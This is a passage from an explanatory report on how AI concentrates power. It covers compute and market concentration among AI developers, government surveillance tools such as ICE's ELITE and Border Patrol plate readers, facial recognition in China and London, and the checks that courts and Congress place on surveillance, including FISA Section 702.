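The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running worldwide, and the five used 38 percent of them. If chips take six months, the total was 12 million and their share was 51 percent. The rest went to smaller developers, image and biology models, and social media recommendation systems, among other uses.

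A new developer needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and few researchers work at the highest level. When Meta wanted to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages.

Revenue is more lopsided than compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

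### Distribution

A developer still has to reach users, and some of the same companies control how it can do that. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models through their clouds, and Google can put its own models into its search engine, which people already use.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rely heavily on Hugging Face, a website with more than 3 million models and 18 million users. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's co-founder Huang (2026) promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. The promise matters because an owner could favour its own products in ways less visible than a ban, such as in search results or technical support. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give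 Nvidia control of a key distribution point, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

### Advantages that grow

A company that leads in AI can earn money that helps it stay ahead. More compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) calls this a cumulative advantage.

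Epoch AI reports that in a single quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Anthropic then agreed to rent one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple what it spent the year before. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause. Smaller developers had to pay the higher price without the same growth in revenue.

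Customers also provide data, since their questions and corrections show a developer where its model fails and help it build a better one. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that companies collect such data through billions of small exchanges in which people give up information for a service, and no single exchange seems worth bargaining over. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition also pushes its price towards zero, and most of the gain goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. The paper calls for writers, researchers and ordinary users to negotiate as groups.

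Cheap copying can also hurt the leading companies. Other developers try to train their models on the output of better ones, which lets them acquire some of a leader's abilities without having its customers or their data.

The advantage that could grow fastest is the use of AI to do AI research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't continue for long, because a year of it would multiply their use by 4,096. Their use of AI may also grow much faster than their discoveries do. If the effect on research is large, a developer could stay ahead by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build the next one. Competitors with equally good models would speed up too, so the gap would widen only if one developer already had a clear lead.

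### From market position to power over decisions

A large market share gives a company power over its customers if they can't easily leave. A business that has built its data, security and staff training around one cloud provider will tolerate much worse terms before it moves. Switching to another developer's model may not reduce this dependence, because both models may run on the same cloud.

Marciniak describes the result as "private governance", in which a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules. People's rights are most at risk when they need a service, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider makes decisions in secret that nobody can effectively review.

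The paper deals with how concentration affects human rights in the European Union. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, but it doesn't make every business decision grounds for a legal claim. Concentration doesn't violate anyone's rights by itself, but it can make rights harder to use. For example, scientists have a right to research freely, but those without enormous computers may be unable to test what a company claims about its best model. If they accept free computing time from that company, they depend on the organisation they are supposed to scrutinise.

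Marciniak's narrative review uses selected examples to show how something can happen, but it can't establish how often it does. Some of the examples are only loosely connected to concentration. In parts of London, data centres compete with new housing for scarce electricity, but the problem would be the same if a hundred small companies built them. Concentration matters more when one customer is large enough to influence a region's plans for its power grid and can threaten to build elsewhere. Governments can still respond, as Ohio has with tariffs that make data centres bear more of the financial risk of expanding the grid.

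Developers also decide how their models behave, including which requests the models refuse and how they answer contested political questions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's products have around a billion users, more than the population of any country except India and China. One change to a default setting can affect that many people, and most of them will never learn about it.

AI companies also try to influence the law. Huang mentions co-writing an open letter with other industry leaders on the economic importance of open-weight models. Such models may well spread access to AI, as the letter argues, but they also create demand for the chips Nvidia sells. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone can limit concentration, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. That judgement is about the companies' resources and doesn't show how often their lobbying succeeds.

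### Rationing the strongest models

Developers have the most direct control over who can use their best models. In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model could discover software weaknesses and exploit them in multi-step attacks without human help. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important computer systems. The partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

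There were good reasons to restrict access. Attackers were likely to get similar models eventually, and an immediate public release would have given them access at the same time as defenders. The restriction gave the companies that maintain widely used software time to find and fix its weaknesses first. Everyone who installed the fixes would be safer, including people who had never heard of the programme.

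It also meant that a private company decided which parts of the world's infrastructure to protect first. Anthropic had no agreed public rules for choosing, and organisations it left out had no independent body to appeal to. Of Marciniak's four conditions, only secrecy is doubtful, since Anthropic announced the programme and named partners. Two of those partners, Google and Amazon, also supply most of Anthropic's compute, so some of the privileged access went to companies that were already powerful.

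This kind of access is exclusive only until another developer trains a comparable model. A lead of a few months may be enough to fix a browser's security flaws, but it would also be enough for less scrupulous people with the same access to break into many systems.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that rates this danger alongside other AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. This one ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 79 percent of whom completed all three rounds. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely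 they thought each level was by 2030.

Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, not meaningfully different from the 3.49 of the three risks tied for first. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with a confidence interval from 12 to 25 percent. They estimated that practical, affordable precautions would reduce this to 11 percent. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

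The experts' 18 percent estimate covers more than a permanent AI dictatorship. The study's category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could be anything from the collapse of democracy around the world to a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026. Different experts may have had very different events in mind.

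Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who specialise in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with a proven record. Some participants had volunteered, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The study is better evidence that experts consider power centralisation one of the most serious AI risks than of how likely disaster is.

The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. They rated the companies that provide chips, cloud computing and data as least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility, although control is most concentrated among these companies. Saeri and colleagues add that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation, so developers and governments could both fail to address the risks.

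### How much competition remains

No company dominates frontier AI development the way TSMC dominates chipmaking. Even OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic has been catching up in revenue and funding. A customer who dislikes one developer's prices or rules can switch to another, at least for models on general sale.

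Open-weight models further limit the leading companies' power. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and developers can't easily withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Open models matter most for ordinary work, where last year's abilities are often good enough, and do less to balance power in hacking or AI research, where a few months' lead may be decisive. Vincent and colleagues point out that profiting from an open model can also take a lot of capital, since somebody has to pay for the computers that run it.

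Prices give mixed evidence about whether a few companies will control advanced AI. AI chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so more companies can afford to reach any fixed level of ability. But the cost of training a frontier model depends on how much compute the leaders use, and OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold each year. Cheaper chips also don't always make computing cheaper to access, as the rise in rental prices in 2026 shows.

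The leading companies also depend on other people's money. The technology companies building data centres spend most of their operating profits on them. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some data centres and that other data centres serve as collateral for loans. If investors lost confidence, they could force the companies to slow down, but they would be acting to protect their returns and might object more strongly to an expensive safety measure than to an abuse of power.

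Measures that can be followed over time mostly show concentration rising:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's share of contract chipmaking (Counterpoint Research) | 69% (late 2024) | 73% (early 2026) | Rising |
| Five largest owners' share of AI compute (Epoch AI) | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (late 2025) | Rising |
| Largest cloud companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (calculated from secwatch.observer) | about 69% (autumn 2025) | 56% (autumn 2026) | Falling |

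The last row reflects a 195 percent rise in Nvidia's sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms. The rise shows that more companies are buying chips in large quantities, but it is weaker evidence of who uses them, because some smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, rent their computers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those two developers could soon use a much larger share of the world's AI compute. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20 percent of it and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they could keep growing at the same rate only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic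 growth dramatically.

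## How AI extends what governments can see and decide

Governments can do things that no AI company can, such as search a home, stop a car or refuse a visa. How often they do so has always depended on how many people they employ. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens. It had many more informers than staff, but it could still watch only part of the population closely. Software can now do much of the work those officers did.

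### The four steps of surveillance

Surveillance involves collecting information about people, linking records about the same person, inferring something from those records, and then acting against that person. AI has changed some of these steps much more than others.

Phones, cameras and websites already record people automatically and at little cost, and AI makes the recordings usable. A roadside camera, for example, takes millions of photographs that nobody has time to look at, but software can read the number plates in them.

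Linking one person's records across databases used to take clerks, since the same person may appear in a dozen databases under different spellings, addresses and account numbers. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now uses a tool called ELITE, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*, language models in ELITE extract addresses from criminal records and warrants that are slow for officers to read. The digital-rights group EFF says the tool also receives addresses from the federal health department, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Immigration officers may therefore have addresses that people gave to get medical care.

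Latin Times reports that a Palantir system at ICE joins 30 to 40 datasets, and that investigative work that used to take hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. If that work used to take three hours per person, an officer who could investigate 600 people a year can now investigate more than 7,000.

Inference means estimating something that isn't in any record, such as whether a driver is smuggling drugs. ELITE gives each person's current address a "confidence score", according to 404 Media's *'ELITE'*. If addresses with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, officers who visit 100 of them will go to about 20 wrong homes. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* points out that such scores fit poorly with US rules on warrants and probable cause.

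Governments usually still need people to act on what AI finds, because an officer has to stop the car or knock on the door. AI has therefore increased the number of people a government can watch much more than the number it can arrest, and agencies use it largely to decide where to send the officers they have. Those officers can still refuse, though they may not know why the software flagged someone. Software could take other actions without an officer, such as cancelling a visa, freezing a payment or adding a name to a list of travellers to search at the airport.

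### Data that governments buy

A government can find out where someone has been by demanding the records, often with a court's permission, or by buying them. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to data brokers, companies that combine personal information from many sources and sell it. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU and CDT, 2026), a filing by two civil-liberties groups in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes several government purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. The military also bought data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app.

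Agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant for data that anyone can buy, so they can search it without going to a judge. A warrant concerns a particular suspect, but a purchased dataset covers everyone who used the app it came from, including their movements before anyone suspected them. An agency that became interested in a protest organiser could look up where that person had slept, worked and worshipped over the past year.

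Brokers often sell location data without names, but this offers little protection, because a phone that is at one house every night and one office every day almost certainly belongs to the person who lives and works there. An analyst could identify the owner of one phone this way in a few minutes, and AI can do it for thousands.

The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies has warned that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives". It said the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had the same effect. The ACLU and CDT, which are campaigning for limits on surveillance, have stronger evidence about what data agencies buy than about what AI does with it. They acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about how the government now uses these tools.

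### Licence-plate cameras on American roads

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can spread authoritarian practices in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that it greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. One example is a US Border Patrol programme that tracks cars. Tau and Burke (2025) describe how it works in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, using interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records.

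The Border Patrol's cameras photograph the number plates of passing vehicles, and software turns each photograph into text with a location. Some of the cameras sit inside orange and yellow roadwork barrels. The agency also gets data from the Drug Enforcement Administration's nationwide network. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 more cameras in 22 states through a private company, Flock Safety. Local police buy plate readers with federal grants, and the Border Patrol then connects those readers to its own system.

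An algorithm looks for journeys that differ from normal "patterns of life", such as a quick trip to the border region and back, and flags them for an agent to examine. The agent may ask local police to stop the car. An officer finds a minor traffic offence to justify the stop, so the driver never learns about the tip. Officers call these "whisper stops".

In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a business meeting and spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. They kept Schott by the road for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. The deputy who made the stop said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott sued, and lawyers in the case cite the remark as evidence that most of the department's searches find nothing suspicious.

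It is hard to tell how well the programme works. One former agent said searches found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region didn't know of any successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Both may be right, since an experienced agent can do better than the algorithm by ignoring most of its flags. The number of drivers affected is unknown.

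Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says that strict policies, federal law and the constitution govern its use of licence-plate readers, but it won't discuss details, citing national security. Former officials say that the Border Patrol has proposed dropping criminal charges to avoid revealing where its cameras are and how it uses them. The lack of information makes it very difficult for a court, a journalist or a driver to challenge the programme.

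### Why searches for rare targets mostly find innocent people

Suppose that a government screens 300 million people to find 3,000 real targets, such as members of a terrorist network. Its software has a sensitivity of 99 percent, meaning that it flags 99 percent of the targets. It has a specificity of 99.9 percent, meaning that it correctly ignores 99.9 percent of everyone else. It would flag:

- 3,000 × 0.99 = 2,970 targets
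- 299,997,000 × 0.001 = about 300,000 other people

The software flags about 303,000 people, of whom only about 1 percent are targets. It wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000, but innocent people outnumber targets by 100,000 to one. For even half of the flags to be right, that error rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

The agency could retest everyone it flagged. A second, equally accurate test would leave about 2,940 targets and 300 innocent people if its errors were independent of the first test's. But second checks often use the same data. If an algorithm flags a journey as odd, an agent who reviews it will probably find it odd too.

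Reviewing 303,000 people would take about 170 full-time staff a year at an hour each, but about 42 at 15 minutes each. Faster review could help innocent people, because the agency can clear them before anyone stops them. But it also makes mass screening practical for agencies that would once have dismissed it as a waste of staff.

An agency is more likely to act on weak evidence when its mistakes do it little harm. If 1 percent of flags are right, stopping everyone flagged makes sense to an agency that values catching one target about 100 times as much as it minds stopping one innocent person. An hour of a deputy's time costs a government little, and most of the other harm from a mistaken stop falls on other people. Texas police, acting at the Border Patrol's request, stopped a driver for Luis Barrios's small trucking company who was carrying customers' cash. Prosecutors brought no charges,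 but Barrios estimates that it cost $20,000 in legal fees to clear the driver's name and recover the trailer.

Lawsuits, elections and bad publicity can make a government care about the harm from mistaken police stops. These pressures work poorly when people don't know why the police stopped them, and worse in a country without free courts or elections. A government that wants to frighten its opponents may even benefit from errors, because people who can't tell what triggers a stop have a reason to avoid anything that might.

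### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest statistical evidence that AI surveillance helps a government stay in control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other public-security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

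They first found that unrest leads the police to buy more of this software. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, was one standard deviation higher than usual, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.) Most of the increase came after the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

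Finding out whether the software reduces protest was harder, because the police buy the most software where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look as if it caused unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They predicted unrest in each prefecture from 18 weather measurements and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial-recognition software.

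A one-standard-deviation increase in the software reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, which makes sense if the police didn't have enough people to watch the footage.

Beraja and colleagues tested other explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that better governance in prefectures that buy a lot of AI doesn't explain the result. Past unrest didn't change how people responded to the weather either.

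Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, real example of what forecasters of AI-enabled coups worry about, which is that a government will need fewer people who could refuse an order. Two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, the software companies had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and were three times as likely to start exporting.

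The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to about half in the simplest version of the analysis. Unlike the weather, the purchases were under people's control, so other measures that police took at the same time could explain part of the result. News reports also record only events, and people who are afraid to protest may be as angry as before. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't show that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

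### What London's police gain from facial recognition

Police in democracies use similar technology to find people wanted for serious crimes. London's Metropolitan Police points cameras at a busy street and compares passing faces with a watchlist, which officers prepare for each operation and delete afterwards. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, these operations led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and gave 10 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

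That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. Scanning 300 million people at that rate would produce 1,000 false alerts, compared with 300,000 in the screening example. The rate would probably rise with a longer watchlist, but recognising a known person's face is still much easier than guessing from someone's travels whether they are a criminal.

Eight of the 10 people whom the system wrongly identified were Black. The police say that the sample is very small and that the imbalance isn't statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If that share were 40 percent and the system treated everyone alike, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that eight or more of the 10 errors involved Black people.

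London also has officers on the spot who can compare the person with the photograph. Facial recognition is more dangerous when police rely on a match without checking it properly. The ACLU and CDT have counted at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after the software misidentified them.

It is less clear how much crime the cameras prevent. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts instead of vans. About 470,000 people walked past, police made 173 arrests, and crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than in the same months a year earlier. The force gives no figures for a similar area without cameras, so its results don't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

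A trial by London's railway police went much worse. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no direct arrests. The two trials scanned similar numbers of people, so the benefits probably depend on where police put the cameras and who they look for.

The Metropolitan Police plans to put live facial recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants Parliament to pass a law on the technology first. The power the cameras give the police depends heavily on the watchlist. The same equipment could search equally well for wanted rapists or protest organisers, and switching lists would take minutes.

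### How automated decisions move power to the people who set the rules

Most government decisions about people concern matters other than crime, such as visas, taxes and benefits. The officials who make them have more discretion than their job descriptions suggest. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make policy, because they decide how to apply general rules to particular people. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers were moving this discretion to the people who design the systems.

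In a visa service where 500 officers each decide 2,000 applications a year, a minister who wants to refuse more people from one country has to send out instructions. Some officers will follow them eagerly, others will find reasons for exceptions, and any of them can tell a journalist. If software decides the same million applications by giving each a risk score, the minister needs only a few technicians to lower the score at which it refuses applicants from that country. The law and the number of cases stay the same, but carrying out the change takes perhaps five people instead of 500.

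An officer who misunderstands a rule may treat 2,000 applicants unfairly in a year, while the same mistake in software that handles a million applicants could affect all of them. Using automated benefits systems, the Dutch and Australian governments wrongly demanded money from very large numbers of people.

Having a human make the final decision helps less than it seems to if software selects which cases that person sees. DHS first presumed that ELITE was a high-impact system, then decided it wasn't because officers review the addresses it extracts and make their own enforcement decisions. But 404 Media reports that ICE uses ELITE's map to find places where many people it might detain may be living. Officers can reject a lead, but they have little reason to visit a neighbourhood that the map leaves blank, which means the software makes much of the choice about where to enforce the law before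 officers review any leads.

There is a good case for taking some decisions away from individual officials, because human discretion can be very unfair. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians seeking asylum at one Miami court had an 88 percent chance of success with one judge and a 5 percent chance with another. Software would at least treat identical applications the same way. It might also make better decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm advising New York judges on whom to release before trial could have reduced crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, and could also have reduced racial disparities. But this was a simulation using past cases, and judges may not use an algorithm's advice as its designers intend.

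AI can also catch fraud that officials don't have time to look for. The US Treasury said that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. This benefits taxpayers, but the total doesn't show how many honest people had their payments delayed. To weigh the benefit against that harm, an agency would also have to publish its number of false alarms.

Automation could make officials easier to hold to account. An independent auditor can't observe how 500 visa officers reach their decisions, but could run thousands of test applications through software and see whom it refuses. This works only if the government admits that it uses the software and gives the auditor access to it. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that many facts about governments' use of AI are hard to observe directly, and proposes looking for traces of AI-written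 text in the documents they publish. That method could reveal that a ministry's staff write reports with a chatbot, but it couldn't detect software that scores visa applications without producing published text.

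## Checks by courts, legislatures and regulators

To check a decision, courts, legislatures and regulators need to know about it, and they need enough expertise to judge it and enough authority to reverse it. For example, an auditor can't test the software a ministry uses to score visa applications without knowing that the ministry uses it.

### How each check works

A legislature can summon witnesses, demand documents, publish what it finds, and then change the law or withhold money. But its members have to know what to ask for, and few have staff who understand AI. An inquiry also needs a majority's support, so a president whose party controls the legislature has much less to fear from one.

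Courts can cancel a decision outright, but only if someone sues and shows that the decision harmed them, which is hard when the decision is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to overseas surveillance without deciding whether the surveillance was legal, because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued couldn't prove that agencies had intercepted their messages.

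Regulators can demand records, employ specialists and impose fines without waiting for a lawsuit, although they struggle to hire people whom AI companies pay many times more. American regulators have also lost much of their independence. Since 1935, the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without good cause. It overruled that precedent by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which made the FTC answerable to the White House. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

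The Supreme Court has ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, though it treated the Federal Reserve separately (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The ruling also means that a new federal AI regulator would probably answer to the president, however carefully Congress tried to insulate it.

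Unlike merger control, competition law also covers companies that grow without buying others. But enforcers have to prove that a company gained or kept a monopoly by excluding rivals, and this takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025. Those remedies cover Google's AI app, Gemini, which didn't exist when the case began.

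Disclosure duties and whistleblowers can supply the information all these bodies need. A disclosure duty covers only the facts lawmakers thought to ask about, and the company usually writes the answer itself. Whistleblowers can reveal facts that lawmakers missed, but only if someone who knows those facts is conscientious enough to report them. Laws against retaliation protect a whistleblower's job, but they help much less when the information is classified, because revealing it may be a crime.

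Governments can also protect themselves by buying AI from several suppliers. An agency can then compare systems and drop a supplier that overcharges or performs badly, provided its staff and data can move to another system. This does less to protect citizens from the government, because an official refused by one supplier can turn to another. Officials can also use contracts to punish a supplier, and courts have ruled twice on such a dispute, between Anthropic and the Department of War.

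### Surveillance oversight from the Church Committee to 2013

American surveillance has tested most of these checks for half a century. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Senator Frank Church led the investigating committee. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, President Ford promised to cooperate, and the committee's staff obtained internal records that no outsider had seen. One was the CIA's list of its own misdeeds, known as the "Family Jewels", which helped staff decide what else to request.

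The committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and examined 110,000 documents. It found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had monitored messages entering and leaving the country, and that the FBI had run a long campaign to disrupt and discredit political groups and individuals, including Martin Luther King Jr. The abuses dated back to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The check worked, but decades late, and it depended on a newspaper story and a president willing to hand over documents.

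Congress responded with a permanent Senate intelligence committee in 1976 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. FISA created a secret court, where the government had to show probable cause that the target of a wiretap was a foreign power or its agent. The judges were independent and could refuse applications, but they heard only the government's side. They rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court was stronger than that figure suggests, because the government often changed applications after judges objected. The presiding judge reported that in one three-month period of 2013, about a quarter of applications had changed substantially.

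In June 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been approving the collection of almost every American's phone records. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges had accepted that everyone's records were relevant, with nobody in the courtroom to argue otherwise.

The other checks then worked fairly quickly. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015. Congress ended it the next month with the USA FREEDOM Act, which also let the secret court hear outside lawyers and required the government to publish versions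 of the court's major opinions. These checks took two years, but they began with a leak for which prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage.

### Section 702 today

The largest remaining dispute is about Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008. Under it, the secret court approves general procedures once a year, and intelligence agencies choose which foreigners abroad to target without a separate order for each. American companies must hand over the targets' calls and messages. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

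The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect messages that Americans send to targets. The FBI can then search the collection for an American by name without a warrant. The bureau reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The drop followed new internal approval procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. The 2025 figure was 34 percent higher than the 2024 figure, though the intelligence agencies' report says it "slightly increased".

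Even these figures may be too low. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track some of its searches. Goitein also pointed out that the same 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help.

AI could make the count less informative, because the count measures how often someone searches for a particular American. A model might read the whole collection and list people who seemed suspicious without any such search, so the reported number could fall while surveillance increased. This case is hypothetical, but the privacy group EPIC (2026) says the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on data it buys.

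Courts have been slow to decide whether these searches are constitutional. Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami on terrorism charges in 2011, and the government told him about the Section 702 surveillance only in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. In February 2025, the trial court in his case became the first to hold that searching the data for information about an American requires a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case was on appeal for the second time in March 2026.

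Supporters of Section 702 think the existing oversight is strong. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says all three branches of government watch the programme so closely that any misuse "would almost certainly become known" to the court and Congress. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme.

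However, one oversight body, the privacy board, has been badly weakened. President Trump removed two of its Democratic members in early 2025, leaving only one of its five seats filled. The Record reports that the board could no longer open or close projects. A judge ruled the removals unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Slaughter*. The *Slaughter* decision leaves the dismissed members with a much weaker case.

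Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to debate the surveillance programme regularly. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders the FISA court has already issued stay in force until they expire. The court had approved a new set on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target.

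Some supporters want to revive the law before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes has warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" next year. More than 25 civil-society groups object that members would have little chance to debate the programme or vote on it separately. The government also hasn't released the court's March order, although the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked it to.

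### When the government buys the data

Agencies can avoid the secret court by buying information. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids phone and internet companies to sell sensitive customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover data brokers, which hardly existed then. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) points out that a phone company can sell the records to a broker, which can sell them to the government.

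The Supreme Court ruled on a related issue in *Chatrie v. United States*, also decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google eventually gave them records of about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The Court held by six votes to three that obtaining such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, even if the user agreed to share them with a company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the ruling probably won't help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google has also stopped keeping such records on its servers.

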